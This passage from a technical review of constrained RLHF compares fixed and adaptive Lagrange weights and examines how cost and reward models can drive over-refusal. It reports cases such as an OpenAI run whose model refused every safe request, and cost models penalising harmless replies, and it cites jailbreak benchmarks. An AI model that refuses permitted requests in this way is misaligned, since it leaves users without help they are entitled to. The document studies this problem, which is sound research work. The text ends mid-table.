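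*Certifiable Safe RLHF* found that a fixed weight did better on safety than an adaptive multiplier. The adaptive multiplier, which ranged from 3 to 10, brought nearly half of the unsafe responses to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a model into giving harmful answers, under the safety threshold. A fixed weight of 30 brought all responses under the threshold, but many of them had low reward. Since 30 is three times the highest adaptive value, the experiment mostly compares a large weight with smaller ones.

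The lost helpfulness is still relevant to over-refusal. This method clips the cost at its safety threshold, which should leave safe responses unaffected, but the researchers found that the large weight suppressed safe and potentially useful answers near the threshold. A likely reason is that the model cannot control its cost exactly. If small changes in wording sometimes push a useful answer over the threshold, a heavy penalty encourages the model to stay well below it. Clipping may therefore protect careful answers less in practice than in the worked example.

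### Tracing the whole curve in safe reinforcement learning

Training simulated robots takes little enough compute to allow a much finer sweep. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained models at 25 fixed weights between 0.1 and 10, with ten random seeds for each. They used the results to estimate the weight that would just meet a given cost limit, then compared that weight with adaptive multipliers.

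In their first version, which covered four navigation tasks, the adaptive multiplier matched the best fixed weight on two tasks and beat it on the other two. The researchers attributed this to learning taking a very different course with the adaptive multiplier, which is the effect Safe RLHF's supporters need. In a 2026 revision, they extended the work to eight tasks, each with two limits, and found no consistent winner. There they tested two adaptive rules, the simple update and Stooke and colleagues' version with a proportional term.

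The four tasks in the table require robots to move fast without breaking a speed limit. Each cell gives the average return, which measures task performance, with the average cost in brackets.

| Task | Cost limit | Fixed weight | Two adaptive rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 25 | 1,292 (6.3) | 1,683 (24.5) and 1,444 (26.6) |
| Walker | 25 | 2,669 (3.0) | 3,128 (22.6) and 3,132 (29.8) |
| Half-cheetah | 25 | 2,862 (4.8) | 2,746 (22.3) and 2,965 (16.8) |
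| Ant | 25 | −2,602 (0.5) | 3,387 (27.8) and 3,332 (18.6) |
| Hopper | 400 | 1,980 (428.9) | 1,683 (357.8) and 1,713 (347.5) |
| Walker | 400 | 4,334 (410.2) | 3,400 (381.7) and 4,089 (417.8) |
| Half-cheetah | 400 | 4,089 (283.8) | 2,940 (315.4) and 3,366 (387.0) |
| Ant | 400 | 4,023 (506.3) | 2,727 (323.5) and 2,204 (376.7) |

Under the strict limit, both adaptive rules earned higher returns than the fixed weight on three of the four tasks. But the fixed-weight models used only a small part of the allowed cost, so they were at a stricter point on the trade-off. Under the loose limit, the fixed weight earned higher returns on all four tasks, though it broke the limit on three. On half-cheetah it had both the highest return and the lowest cost. Many of these averages are over seeds with very different results, most of all for the fixed weight on ant under the strict limit, where the standard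 deviation was 6,697.

Spoor and colleagues plotted these results against the frontier they had traced with fixed weights. Even the runs that missed their limit mostly came close to that frontier. The consistent difference was in how closely each method hit the intended cost. The adaptive rules usually landed nearer to it, while the fixed weight often missed by a wide margin, even with 25 weights to guide the choice. This supports adaptation as a way to reach a chosen point, but offers little evidence that it reaches better ones.

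Two later robotics papers also report mixed results. In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026), an adaptive multiplier seemed to succeed on an ant task, reaching a return of 2,715 during training. But the final model had a return of −628 and an average cost of 6.1 in its worst tenth of episodes. Models with fixed weights averaged a return of 2,656 over three seeds, with a cost of 0.9 in their worst tenth of episodes. The adaptive result came from a single seed, and the researchers caution that it does not show that fixed weights are better in general.

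*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) comes closer to isolating the multiplier's effect. It concerns models that improve at a task by using a record of earlier attempts, without further changes to their parameters. The researchers ran the same trained model with an adaptive multiplier and with a fixed one chosen on training tasks, so adaptation could not change what the model had learned in training. In three environments, adaptation reduced the violation rate by 0.010 to 0.023. Return was about the same in one of them, but in the other two adaptation traded some return for fewer violations.

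### A limit states the target

The practical argument for adaptation holds even if both methods have the same frontier. A developer usually has a requirement in mind, which a weight does not express. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that choosing a poor weight means solving the wrong problem, however well the training goes. In their example, at least half of a neural network's parameters must be zero. Finding a suitable fixed weight took seven full training runs, two to bracket the target and five to narrow the range, while a method that worked directly with the requirement needed only one.

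In another example, a classifier had to assign an average probability of at least 70% to one class. Adaptive training met this target with multiplier step sizes that differed by orders of magnitude, but no fixed weight from the same grid of values met it. The fixed weights may have failed partly because some trade-offs can't be reached with any fixed weight, but fixed weights are hard to tune even when the desired trade-off is reachable. A weight that works for one model may also fail for the next, because the right weight depends on the scales of both reward and cost.

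An adaptive multiplier can take far less computing time than a search over fixed weights. Spoor and colleagues used about 23 hours of processor time on each run, so the 250 fixed-weight runs for one task took about 5,750 hours, while ten runs with an adaptive multiplier took about 230. A developer looking for a single weight would not need such a thorough search. The full sweep also shows the trade-off at every limit, whereas an adaptive multiplier needs a new run whenever the limit changes.

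The target is harder to state for language models. Requiring half of the parameters to be zero is unambiguous, but an average cost of −3 has no obvious meaning for users. A developer who wants fewer than 1% of answers to be harmful must still find out which average cost achieves that, which can take several training runs.

*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by setting the cost to 1 when a response breaks a rule and 0 when it does not. The average cost is then the share of responses that break the rule, so a limit of 0.01 means that at most 1% may do so. Using such a cost for harm would also remove an incentive to over-refuse, as clipping does in the worked example, because every safe response would have a cost of 0. Girgis and colleagues tested the method on a grid-based game, driving and mathematics, where rule-breaking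 is easier to detect than harm.

Girgis and colleagues also found that the multiplier can fail to reflect how much influence cost has relative to reward. Their optimiser, GRPO, samples several responses to each prompt and divides their scores by the standard deviation within the group. If reward has a standard deviation of 2 in a group and cost has one of 0.5, then at λ = 1 cost has a quarter of reward's influence. This balance varies between groups, and when there are several limits, changing one multiplier also changes the influence of the others. Training was more stable when they standardised reward and each cost separately before combining them.

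Adaptive methods also have settings to tune. According to OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, part of the documentation for a safe reinforcement learning library, a high starting value or step size for λ can lead to low reward, while low ones can leave the limit unmet. Dai and colleagues changed both between rounds, starting λ at 1, then 0.5, then 1 again, and raising the step size from 0.01 to 0.04. Ramirez and colleagues reply that a step size affects only how well training solves the problem, while a weight determines which problem it solves. The distinction is less clear for a language model, because an overshoot during a short training run can leave the model refusing too much.

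A limit does make some of these failures easier to notice. If the average cost ends up far below τ, the developer knows that training reduced it more than required and may have given up helpful answers unnecessarily. A model trained with a fixed weight could have the same average cost, but the developer would have no stated limit to compare it with.

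## The case that a cost limit only selects a weight

If a cost limit only selects a weight, a developer whose adaptive multiplier settles at λ = 0.7 could have fixed the weight at 0.7 from the start. A tight limit and a large fixed weight would then cause the same refusals, and switching between them could not reduce those refusals. The argument rests on a result about training with a KL penalty, which Huang and colleagues and Chittepu and colleagues both use.

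### The best model for a fixed weight

Leave the limit aside at first. For a fixed λ, training maximises

E[r − λc] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

If training could produce any distribution over responses, the best one would be π_λ, the reweighted reference model described earlier. It multiplies each response's reference probability by exp((r − λc)/β), then divides by the total, Z, so that the probabilities for each prompt add up to 1. Substituting this formula into KL(π ‖ π_λ) and rearranging gives, for any distribution π over responses to one prompt,

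E[r − λc] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β ln Z − β · KL(π ‖ π_λ).

The left side is the training objective. On the right, β ln Z does not depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions match, so the objective has a unique maximum at π = π_λ.

Take the borderline question about cleaning products from the worked example, with the same invented scores. Suppose the reference model answers directly 60% of the time, answers carefully 30% and refuses 10%, and that β = 1. The table gives the best model for each of four weights.

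| λ | Direct answer | Careful answer | Refusal | Average reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84% | 15% | 1% | 2.82 | 0.66 |
| 0.5 | 64% | 32% | 4% | 2.56 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 36% | 48% | 16% | 2.03 | −0.61 |
| 2 | 3% | 28% | 69% | 0.65 | −2.33 |

Average cost falls from each row to the next. It cannot rise as λ increases, because the variance that sets its rate of decline cannot be negative.

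### From a limit to a weight

The best model at λ = 1, π_λ, has an average cost of −0.61. If another model had the same cost or less and a higher reward after subtracting the KL penalty, it would beat π_λ on the full objective at λ = 1. That is impossible because π_λ maximizes that objective. So training with the weight fixed at λ = 1 gives the best model under a cost limit of −0.61. The same argument works for any other weight and the cost it leads to.

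Every limit above −3, the cost of a refusal, corresponds to a weight λ. Average cost changes smoothly with λ, so as λ rises from 0, the cost passes through every value from 0.66 down towards −3. A limit of −2, for example, corresponds to a weight between 1 and 2. For any limit of 0.66 or looser, the weight is 0, because a model trained only for helpfulness already meets the limit. A limit of −3 has no finite weight, because only a model that always refuses would meet it, and no model can meet a limit below −3. Huang and colleagues exclude both cases by assuming that some model's cost is strictly below the limit.

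λ* denotes the weight that matches a given cost limit. If an adaptive multiplier settles at a positive value and the model is optimal for that value, the value must be λ*. Training at every limit therefore traces the same curve as training at every weight.

Chittepu and colleagues call λ* a shadow price for harmfulness. It is the rate at which the best achievable objective, reward minus the KL penalty, improves as the developer loosens the limit. In the example, tightening the limit from 0.20 to −0.61 lowers that objective from 2.54 to 1.91. The average loss is 0.77 per unit of cost, which lies between the values of λ* at the two limits, 0.5 and 1.

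The weight that a limit selects is also the slope of the frontier, once the KL penalty is counted as part of helpfulness. *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the revised version of Spoor and colleagues' robotics study, uses the slope of return against cost to judge how restrictive a limit is. On one navigation task, tightening the limit below a cost of about 20 sharply reduced the return, while loosening it beyond that gained little. A limit's numerical value therefore gives little indication of how much it will reduce helpfulness.

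### Finding the price

To find λ*, take the highest value of the objective at each λ and add λτ. The result is the dual function:

g(λ) = β · E[ln Z] + λτ,

where E averages over prompts. Its slope is τ minus the average cost of π_λ. The function falls while the cost is over the limit and rises once the cost is under it, so its lowest point is at λ*. Because average cost never rises with λ, the slope never decreases. The function is therefore convex, or bowl-shaped, and a search cannot get stuck in a false minimum.

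With τ = −0.61 in the example, g is 2.67 at λ = 0, 2.13 at 0.5, 1.91 at 1 and 2.85 at 2. The minimum, 1.91, equals the best model's reward minus its KL penalty under that limit. This equality is called strong duality.

The dual function also lets developers estimate λ* before they train anything, because Z is an average over responses from the reference model, which they can store in advance. Robotics researchers generally can't do this. Spoor and colleagues cite a warning that finding λ* in robotics can be as hard as solving the whole learning problem.

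### What the equivalence covers

The curve is specific to one reference model, reward model, cost model and value of β. Changing any of them can change the curve, so two methods are comparable only if all four match. They do not all match across rounds in Dai and colleagues' experiments, because each round had a new reference model and new scoring models. Their scaling also strengthens the effective KL penalty as λ rises, so a matching fixed-weight run would need the same λ and the same effective β.

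The equivalence also applies to reward minus the KL penalty, not to reward alone. A model that moves further from the reference model may have a higher reward at the same cost without contradicting the theorem. Plots of reward against cost can therefore make one method look better just because its KL penalty was weaker.

Under these conditions, the order in which training targets helpfulness and cost does not affect the optimum. *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024) uses the fact that the reweighting factor is the product of exp(r/β) and exp(−λc/β). A developer can first train for helpfulness, then use the resulting model as the reference for a second stage that only reduces cost. If both stages reach their optimum, the final model is the same as if the developer had trained on r − λc throughout. Any benefit from changing the pressure on cost over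 time must therefore come from training that stops short of the optimum.

### Computing the weight before training

Huang and colleagues turned the theorem into a training method. They started from a reproduction of Alpaca-7B and used the reward and cost models from the first round of Safe RLHF. They drew 128 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and scored them. They then used the same stored scores to search for the λ* that matched each of eight safety margins, where a margin is the required reduction in average cost.

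They then trained one model at each weight, keeping the weight fixed throughout training. For each pair of responses in a dataset, they computed r − λ*c for both responses and chose one at random as the preferred response, using the Bradley–Terry probability given by the difference. They then fitted the language model to these choices with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a form of supervised training on labelled pairs. The method, which they call MoCAN, does not require the language model to generate new responses during training.

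The table compares the predicted fall in average cost with the fall they measured on test prompts.

| λ | Predicted fall in cost | Measured fall (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −1.42 | −1.48 to −0.90 |
| 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.67 |
| 0.50 | 1.20 | 1.24 to 1.91 |
| 0.75 | 2.82 | 2.49 to 3.07 |
| 0.90 | 3.47 | 3.61 to 4.14 |
| 1.13 | 4.24 | 3.89 to 4.38 |
| 1.25 | 4.54 | 4.10 to 4.67 |
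| 2.0 | 5.39 | 5.00 to 5.39 |

Six of the eight predictions lie within the measured range, and in the other two cases the trained model was slightly safer than predicted. At λ = 0.10 the cost rose because the pressure to be helpful outweighed the small penalty on harm. The effect of increasing the weight also shrinks quickly. Going from 0.10 to 0.50 lowered the predicted cost by 2.62, while going from 1.25 to 2.0 lowered it by only 0.85.

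This is good evidence that a developer can choose a fixed weight in advance and come close to a cost target, which removes one of the main practical advantages of an adaptive multiplier. It is weaker evidence that the trained models reached the theoretical optimum. With β at 0.1, a response whose combined score is 1 point higher counts about 22,000 times as much in the estimate, so one or two of the 128 stored responses probably largely determine the estimate for each prompt. The prediction is then close to picking the best of 128 responses, and the true optimum could be better. The same cost model guided the training and measured the result, so the experiment tests whether the method hits its target, not whether people would find the answers safer.

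Too few samples bias the estimate of λ* towards over-refusal. Huang and colleagues found that λ* stabilised with about 600 prompts for reasonably large margins, but was too high with fewer than about 100 responses per prompt, especially under strict margins. A small sample contains few responses that are both helpful and very low in cost, so the limit seems harder to meet than it is.

Their second method, PeCAN, needs no separate reward or cost model. It trains one model only on helpfulness preferences and another only on safety preferences, then scores a response by how much more likely each model is to produce it than the reference model is. PeCAN did slightly worse than MoCAN, and the researchers attributed this mainly to these probabilities being inaccurate measures of people's preferences.

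With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, MoCAN was the safest of the methods compared at any given level of helpfulness. The others included Beaver-v1, Dai and colleagues' adaptive-multiplier model, so a method with a fixed weight outperformed one with an adaptive multiplier, the reverse of Dai and colleagues' result. But the two methods also differed in their training algorithm and data, so the comparison cannot show that the fixed weight was responsible.

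The saving in computing time is easier to explain, because an adaptive method needs fresh responses to update λ, while MoCAN uses stored ones. Each MoCAN model took about 15 hours on a single mid-range graphics processor. Dai and colleagues did not report how long Safe RLHF took, but Huang and colleagues expected it to take 40 to 60 hours on a more powerful processor.

### Calibrating the weight for a frozen model

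Chittepu and colleagues use the same theorem in the selection method described earlier, which keeps the best-scoring of 20 responses from a frozen model. They call it LARA (Lagrangian Reward Augmentation). To estimate λ*, they drew 20 responses to each of 2,000 prompts. They then re-estimated λ* on 10,000 random resamples of this data, which took about two minutes in total, and used the 97.5th percentile of these estimates as a cautious value.

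For Llama 3.2 3B, they varied the limit and recorded the weight and the resulting average cost.

| Cost limit τ | λ* | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| −2.00 | 0 | −3.503 |
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.503 |
| −3.50 | 0.066 | −3.641 |
| −3.75 | 0.266 | −3.887 |
| −4.00 | 0.605 | −4.131 |
| −4.25 | 1.662 | −4.376 |
| −4.50 | 17.373 | −4.519 |
| −5.00 | None | Limit out of reach |

The first two limits give cost a weight of zero because choosing responses for helpfulness alone already meets them. After that the weight rises slowly, then very steeply. At a limit of −4.50 it is almost 29 times as high as at −4.00, and lowering a response's cost by 0.1 counts as much as 1.7 units of reward. A refusal among the 20 responses could then easily be chosen over a safe and useful answer with a slightly higher cost. Chittepu and colleagues did not count refusals, so they could not confirm this.

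The main experiments with this model used the limit of −4, where raising the weight from about 0.6 to 2.0 reduced helpfulness and improved harmlessness only slightly. In the table, nearly tripling the weight from 0.605 to 1.662 lowered the average cost by only about 0.25, which may explain the small gain. With the larger Llama 3.1 8B, the calibrated weight also met the limit.

For Qwen2.5-3B, the researchers set a limit of 0.8 and found a λ* of 2.0, the value that over-penalised Llama. They chose a looser limit because Qwen's responses had a higher average cost to begin with.

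The weight also depends on how many responses the method can choose from. Chittepu and colleagues advise sampling at least as many responses per prompt as were used to estimate λ*, since otherwise the weight will be too aggressive. By the same logic, a limit of −5 cannot be met only when the method picks from 20 of the original model's responses. Training can make a model often produce responses that the original model rarely would.

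They also prove that the estimate approaches λ* as the numbers of prompts and responses grow, but the bound is too loose to show how many are enough. Even with scores between −1 and 1, a search that stops at λ = 1, and β = 0.1, the error term for 20 responses per prompt exceeds 10³³. The measured costs are therefore much better evidence that the calibration works.

A fully trained Safe RLHF model had the best trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness in the study, both on separate reward and cost models and in GPT-4o-mini's ratings. This advantage could come entirely from training rather than from the adaptive multiplier, because training changed the Safe RLHF model's parameters, while LARA could only choose among responses from a frozen model. To isolate the multiplier's effect, the researchers would have had to train another model with λ fixed, using the same optimiser, data and KL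 penalty.

### Why trained networks may depart from the theorem

The theorem describes the best distribution over all possible responses, but developers train a network that has a limited number of parameters, with a limited number of noisy updates. Adaptive and fixed weights could therefore produce different models.

One objection is that an adaptive multiplier may never settle at λ*. Huang and colleagues point out that standard updates to the model and the multiplier need not converge even when the problem is convex. Each update changes the other's target, so the two can keep circling the optimum, much like the swings that Stooke and colleagues observed in robots. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) describes it as an open question whether such updates can guarantee a good final model, rather than a good average over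 training. An adaptive run may therefore do worse than fixed-weight training at λ*, so this objection does not favour adaptive multipliers.

Unfinished training could favour either method. In Ji and colleagues' experiment with images and text, the adaptive multiplier λ fell to zero, yet the final model was safer than one trained only for helpfulness. If the two runs had the same reference model, reward model and KL penalty, the theorem implies that they would reach the same model after enough training with λ at zero. The safer model probably kept some effects of the earlier pressure on cost. A developer might benefit from stopping at that point, but further training could remove the benefit.

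The choice of optimiser can also change the trade-off curve. Spoor and colleagues mainly used PPO, but in preliminary results, soft actor-critic gave differently shaped trade-offs on the same kind of robot tasks. A theoretical optimum would not depend on the algorithm used to find it. With PPO, average cost still fell steadily as λ rose on all eight tasks, consistent with the theorem. Practical training can therefore keep the general relationship between weight and cost while missing the best trade-off.

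*Alignment of large language models with constrained learning* (2025) most directly challenges the weight that Huang and colleagues compute. They choose λ* as if training could produce any distribution, but a network can produce only some of them. The problem is not convex in the network's parameters, so the best weight for the network may differ from λ*, and for some limits no fixed weight may work. The paper proves that the resulting loss is small if the network can closely approximate the ideal distribution. Its method trains the model at one weight, measures the model's cost, adjusts the weight and trains again. In the paper's experiments, this method met the limits more closely and reached better trade-offs than a single run at the precomputed λ*.

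Meeting the limits more closely fits the view that a limit only selects a weight. The precomputed weight was slightly wrong for the network, and measuring the trained model corrected it, but a developer who knew the corrected weight could have used it from the start. The better trade-offs are harder to explain this way, because a wrong weight should only move a model along the trade-off curve. They suggest that repeated training improved the model. However, the repeated rounds also gave it more training than a single run, so the changing weight may not be the cause.

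## The case that the cost model sets the frontier

The best achievable trade-offs between helpfulness and harmlessness depend on the reward model and the cost model, and researchers who attribute over-refusal to these models want to change them. If the cost model favours refusals, a better optimiser will only produce them more reliably.

In the worked example, the cost model scores the careful answer to a borderline prompt at −1 and the refusal at −3. Suppose a new cost model scored both at −3. The careful answer's training score would be 2 + 3λ and the refusal's 3λ, so the careful answer would score higher at every weight λ. Under a limit of −3.5, the language model could then answer every prompt and get an average reward of 2.5, compared with 1.5 under the old scores.

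However, a lower cost score does not make an answer safer. If careful answers really are riskier than refusals, the new cost model's scores just don't reflect the difference. Evidence that a better signal moved the frontier therefore has to come from outside the cost model, preferably from human ratings of the responses.

### How rankings can misplace a safe response

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* makes the most detailed case against the standard cost model, which Dai and colleagues trained on both rankings and safe/unsafe labels. A prompt with k responses allows k(k − 1)/2 comparisons but only k labels. With five responses, there are ten comparisons and five labels, so the rankings can outweigh the labels.

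The paper illustrates this with two kinds of safe response. One is very safe and has a fixed cost of −0.9. The other is slightly less harmless and has a cost C that training must determine. Each comparison pushes C up, away from −0.9, and each label pushes it down, below zero. The two forces balance when

(k − 1)/2 = σ(C) · (1 + exp(C + 0.9)).

With four responses, C is about −0.12. With five, it is about 0.12, so the cost model classifies the response as harmful even though people labelled it safe. With ten, it is about 0.81.

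This result depends on keeping the other cost at −0.9. A real cost model could instead lower that score and satisfy both the comparisons and the labels, unless a penalty on large scores prevented it. Dai and colleagues also paired each prompt with two responses, which gives one comparison for every two labels. For k = 2, the formula puts C at about −1.0, well inside the safe range. Rankings can therefore outweigh labels, but this argument does not show that they did so in Safe RLHF.

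### Scores that follow words

Direct tests of Safe RLHF's cost model are more worrying. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* reports the model's scores on a scale from 0 to 1, where anything above 0.5 counts as unsafe. A novelist asked how a character could pick a lock, and the reply, which said this was impossible without a lockpick and suggested calling a locksmith, scored 0.80. A refusal to help steal government data, which called the idea dangerous and unethical, scored 0.70. People labelled both replies safe. An explanation of how forensic investigators detect poison scored 0.60, and tips for killing time at an airport scored 0.59. The researchers conclude that the cost model reacts to words such as "lock picking" and "dangerous" regardless of context.

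Refusals can also get high cost scores. A refusal to suggest a good place to commit a murder scored 0.985, much higher than the airport tips. But training compares responses to the same prompt, so if a sensitive question raises the cost of every possible reply equally, the increase cancels out and would have no effect under a fixed weight. Under a cost limit, however, it raises the average cost, and λ has to rise to bring the average back down.

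Suppose the cost model in the worked example adds 1 to the cost of every reply to a borderline prompt. Careful answers then no longer meet a limit of −2.5, and the best model must refuse half of the borderline prompts. Sensitivity to keywords can therefore cause over-refusal even when the cost model does not favour refusals on any individual prompt.

The researchers also tested the cost model on 1,000 labelled responses from Safe RLHF's own data. It correctly identified all 534 unsafe responses but only 44 of the 466 safe ones, an accuracy of 57.8%. Dai and colleagues reported about 85% or more for each of their cost models, so the two tests must have differed, perhaps in the version of the model or the cut-off. A misplaced cut-off would produce this pattern of errors, and developers could correct for that by loosening the limit or using Huang and colleagues' safety margin, without training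 a new cost model.

### A classifier with a switched penalty

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (CS-RLHF) replaces the cost model with a classifier that estimates the probability that a response is unsafe. The researchers trained the classifier on 2,500 prompt–response pairs labeled safe or unsafe but not ranked, so rankings cannot push a safe response over the threshold. They deliberately included harmless responses that contain sensitive words.

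When the researchers trained the classifier on Safe RLHF's data instead, it correctly identified 444 of the 466 safe responses and 526 of the 534 unsafe ones. This is much better than the old cost model's result, but dropping the rankings may not be the only reason, because the classifier started from Llama 2's 7-billion-parameter chat model, which the researchers chose partly because it already had safety training.

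The labels can also cause over-refusal. The researchers labelled information unsafe if it could help someone cause harm, whatever the user's purpose. Under this rule, an explanation of server hacking is unsafe even if the user wants to defend a server. One response suggested how citizens in a dystopian story might smuggle information past surveillance, using secret codes, hidden messages in art and private networks. People labelled it unsafe, and the classifier scored it 0.994.

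The assistant trained with CS-RLHF gave the novelist the locksmith reply. The classifier scored that reply close to zero, even though it evaded a harmless request. GPT-5 answered the same question by writing the scene without explaining any technique. A classifier can therefore handle context better than the old cost model and still give an unhelpful reply an excellent score.

The same problem affects the paper's results on XSTest, Röttger and colleagues' set of safe and unsafe prompts. The classifier scored 0.91 on Safe RLHF's responses and 0.96 on CS-RLHF's, while the old cost model scored 0.07 and 0.32. These scores measure the accuracy of the cost models, not the behavior of the assistants. On a safe prompt, a cost model is counted as correct if it rates the response safe, even if the response is an unnecessary refusal. For example, when an assistant was asked how to eliminate jobs at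 a company, it replied that this is never a good idea, and the classifier rated the reply safe. The scores suggest that the classifier raises fewer false alarms, but they cannot show that its assistant refuses less.

CS-RLHF also changes how training uses the cost. Leaving out the KL penalty, it maximises

E[r] − λ · max(E[c] − τ, 0).

When a batch's average cost is over the limit, training penalises cost with the full weight λ, which was 20 in the researchers' main training runs. Otherwise it ignores cost, so the penalty switches on and off, although the researchers call it fixed.

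They prove that if rewards are at most R_max in absolute value and λ is at least R_max/ε, the best model under the penalty exceeds the limit by at most ε and earns at least as much reward as the best model that meets the limit. A model that exceeded the limit by more than ε would incur a penalty larger than any reward it could earn. With rewards between 0 and 1 and λ = 20, the violation could be at most 0.05. The proof assumes that some model within the limit has an average reward of at least zero. If rewards can be as low as −R_max, λ has to be twice as large.

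Under the assumptions of Huang and colleagues' theorem, the switched penalty reaches the same frontier as a cost limit. In the earlier example with β = 1, a limit of −0.61 corresponds to a weight of 1. A switched penalty with λ = 20 would have the same best model, whereas an ordinary fixed weight of 20 would make the model refuse almost every time. The switch makes an overly large λ less harmful, but it cannot improve the best trade-off.

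Training may not provide that protection. When the average is over the limit, the penalty lowers the cost of every response in the batch, including safe ones. This could help explain why the researchers' test with λ = 30 suppressed useful answers that were already safe.

### Separating the signal from the penalty

People preferred CS-RLHF's responses to Safe RLHF's by a modest margin. Across 1,172 prompts, CS-RLHF won 602 comparisons and lost 503 on helpfulness, and won 677 and lost 455 on harmlessness. The rest were ties. Counting each tie as half a win, CS-RLHF's win rate was about 54% on helpfulness and 59% on harmlessness.

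The researchers also compared CS-RLHF with SACPO, the two-stage method from *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization*, which does not use the new classifier. CS-RLHF won 695 to 461 on helpfulness but only 554 to 509 on harmlessness. The classifier rated 919 of CS-RLHF's responses safe and 922 of SACPO's. SACPO therefore achieved similar safety without the new cost model, although its responses were less helpful.

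CS-RLHF changed both the cost model and the penalty, so the researchers trained a model with each combination. People then judged the models' responses to some of the researchers' own prompts and to 200 prompts from JailbreakBench, a public test of resistance to jailbreaks.

| Cost model | Penalty | Own prompts: safe | Own prompts: safe and helpful | JailbreakBench: safe | JailbreakBench: safe and helpful |
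|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Adaptive multiplier | 64.0% | 59.2% | 57.0% | 47.0% |
| Safe RLHF | Switched | 70.3% | 63.0% | 67.5% | 62.5% |
| Classifier | Adaptive multiplier | 75.3% | 65.6% | 71.0% | 64.5% |
| Classifier | Switched | 93.6% | 90.3% | 91.5% | 85.5% |

Changing only the classifier helped slightly more than changing only the penalty. On JailbreakBench, it raised the share of safe and helpful responses by 17.5 percentage points, compared with 15.5 for the penalty, a difference of four prompts. On the researchers' own prompts, changing the classifier added 6.4 points and changing the penalty added 3.8, but changing both added 31.1, about three times the sum of the separate gains.

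These results suggest that the signal matters, but they don't show that the optimiser is unimportant. Most of the gain on the researchers' own prompts appeared only when both changed. This may be because the classifier's scores lie between 0 and 1, so a given λ puts less pressure on the model than it would with a cost model whose scores cover a wider range. An adaptive multiplier tuned for the old scores might respond too weakly to the new ones. To test this, the researchers would have had to retune the multiplier for the classifier.

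The experiment also provides little evidence about over-refusal. CS-RLHF gave unsafe responses to 8.5% of JailbreakBench prompts, compared with 43.0% for Safe RLHF, but the researchers did not report how often either assistant refused harmless requests.

### When the cost model underestimates harm

Errors in a cost model can also make training too permissive. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, argue that ranking models tend to underestimate average cost when a few outcomes are disastrous. Suppose nine robot runs each have a cost of 10 and the tenth has a cost of 200. The average is 29, which exceeds a limit of 20. A cost model could score the nine low-cost runs at −1 and the disastrous one at +3. These scores would rank the runs correctly and put each on the right side of zero, but they would average −0.6, which appears safe.

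The PbCRL method requires unsafe runs to score above a positive number δ instead of just above zero. This stretches the high end of the cost range and raises the average. Another term in the training loss encourages larger differences between scores, because nearly equal scores provide little training signal.

The researchers tested this on simulated robots, where they knew the true cost. The table gives average return, with true cost in brackets, for three navigation tasks.

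| Task and cost limit | True cost used in training | PbCRL | Standard ranking model | RLSF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, 20 | 23.50 (20.70) | 23.41 (18.50) | 24.26 (26.97) | 5.78 (8.20) |
| Push, 35 | 4.77 (36.17) | 3.20 (34.86) | 4.09 (41.85) | 1.07 (20.05) |
| Button, 40 | 8.96 (38.25) | 8.73 (37.51) | 9.01 (50.78) | −2.01 (4.26) |

With the standard ranking model, robots broke the true limit on all three tasks. With RLSF, an earlier method that also learns costs from feedback, they were too cautious. On the Goal task, the learned cost was about 90 when the true cost was about 8, and the robots used little of the cost they were allowed and earned a much lower return. This is the robotic counterpart of over-refusal, and the exaggerated cost is the likely cause. The robots also became overly cautious under PbCRL when δ was 2 instead of 1.

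Li and colleagues then tried the methods on Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model, using Safe RLHF's data. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the responses against those of another model, which the researchers do not name.

| Training method | Wins on helpfulness | Wins on harmlessness | Average reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 72.5% | 60.7% | 2.78 | −0.57 |
| RLSF | 60.4% | 54.2% | 1.31 | 1.10 |
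| Safe RLHF | 79.4% | 76.5% | 4.05 | −2.97 |
| PbCRL | 80.7% | 82.1% | 4.22 | −3.03 |

Training only for reward already produced more wins than losses on harmlessness. It also produced a lower reward than Safe RLHF, which is surprising because reward was its only objective. Both results make sense if helpful responses in this data also tend to be less harmful, because training the model to lower cost then raises reward too and moves the model further from the reference model. The reward-only run may also have ended with a lower reward because it stopped too early.

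PbCRL had the best result in every column, as the third view predicts for a better cost estimate. But its lead over Safe RLHF was only 1.3 percentage points on helpfulness and 5.6 on harmlessness. The researchers call these experiments preliminary, and the table doesn't include variation between runs or refusal rates.

### When refusals earn a high reward

A failed training run at OpenAI is the clearest case of a training signal causing over-refusal. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) trained a model on human rankings, and it refused every safe request in their evaluation set. They traced the problem to the rankings for safe prompts, only a third of which included a refusal as a bad response. Good refusals therefore outnumbered bad ones three to one in the safety data, and the reward model scored refusals of safe requests almost as highly as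 real answers.

Safety comparisons made up only 1% of the reward model's training data, yet they were enough to make the assistant refuse too often. To fix this, the researchers replaced one of the worse responses to each safe prompt with a refusal. After retraining, their large model refused about 16% of safe prompts. The fix changed the reward data but not the optimiser, which is strong evidence that the reward signal can cause over-refusal by itself.

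The researchers then developed rule-based rewards, which score the kind of reply directly. They broke their safety policy into simple statements, such as "the response contains an apology" or "the response complies with the request". A grader language model estimates the probability that each statement is true. Training adds a weighted sum of these probabilities to the score from a reward model that measures only helpfulness. The researchers set the weights so that the right kind of reply ranks highest for each prompt, which means the model immediately loses reward if it refuses a safe request.

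People who knew the safety policy well judged the results without knowing which model had written each response.

| Training signal for safety | Free of unsafe content | Safe requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
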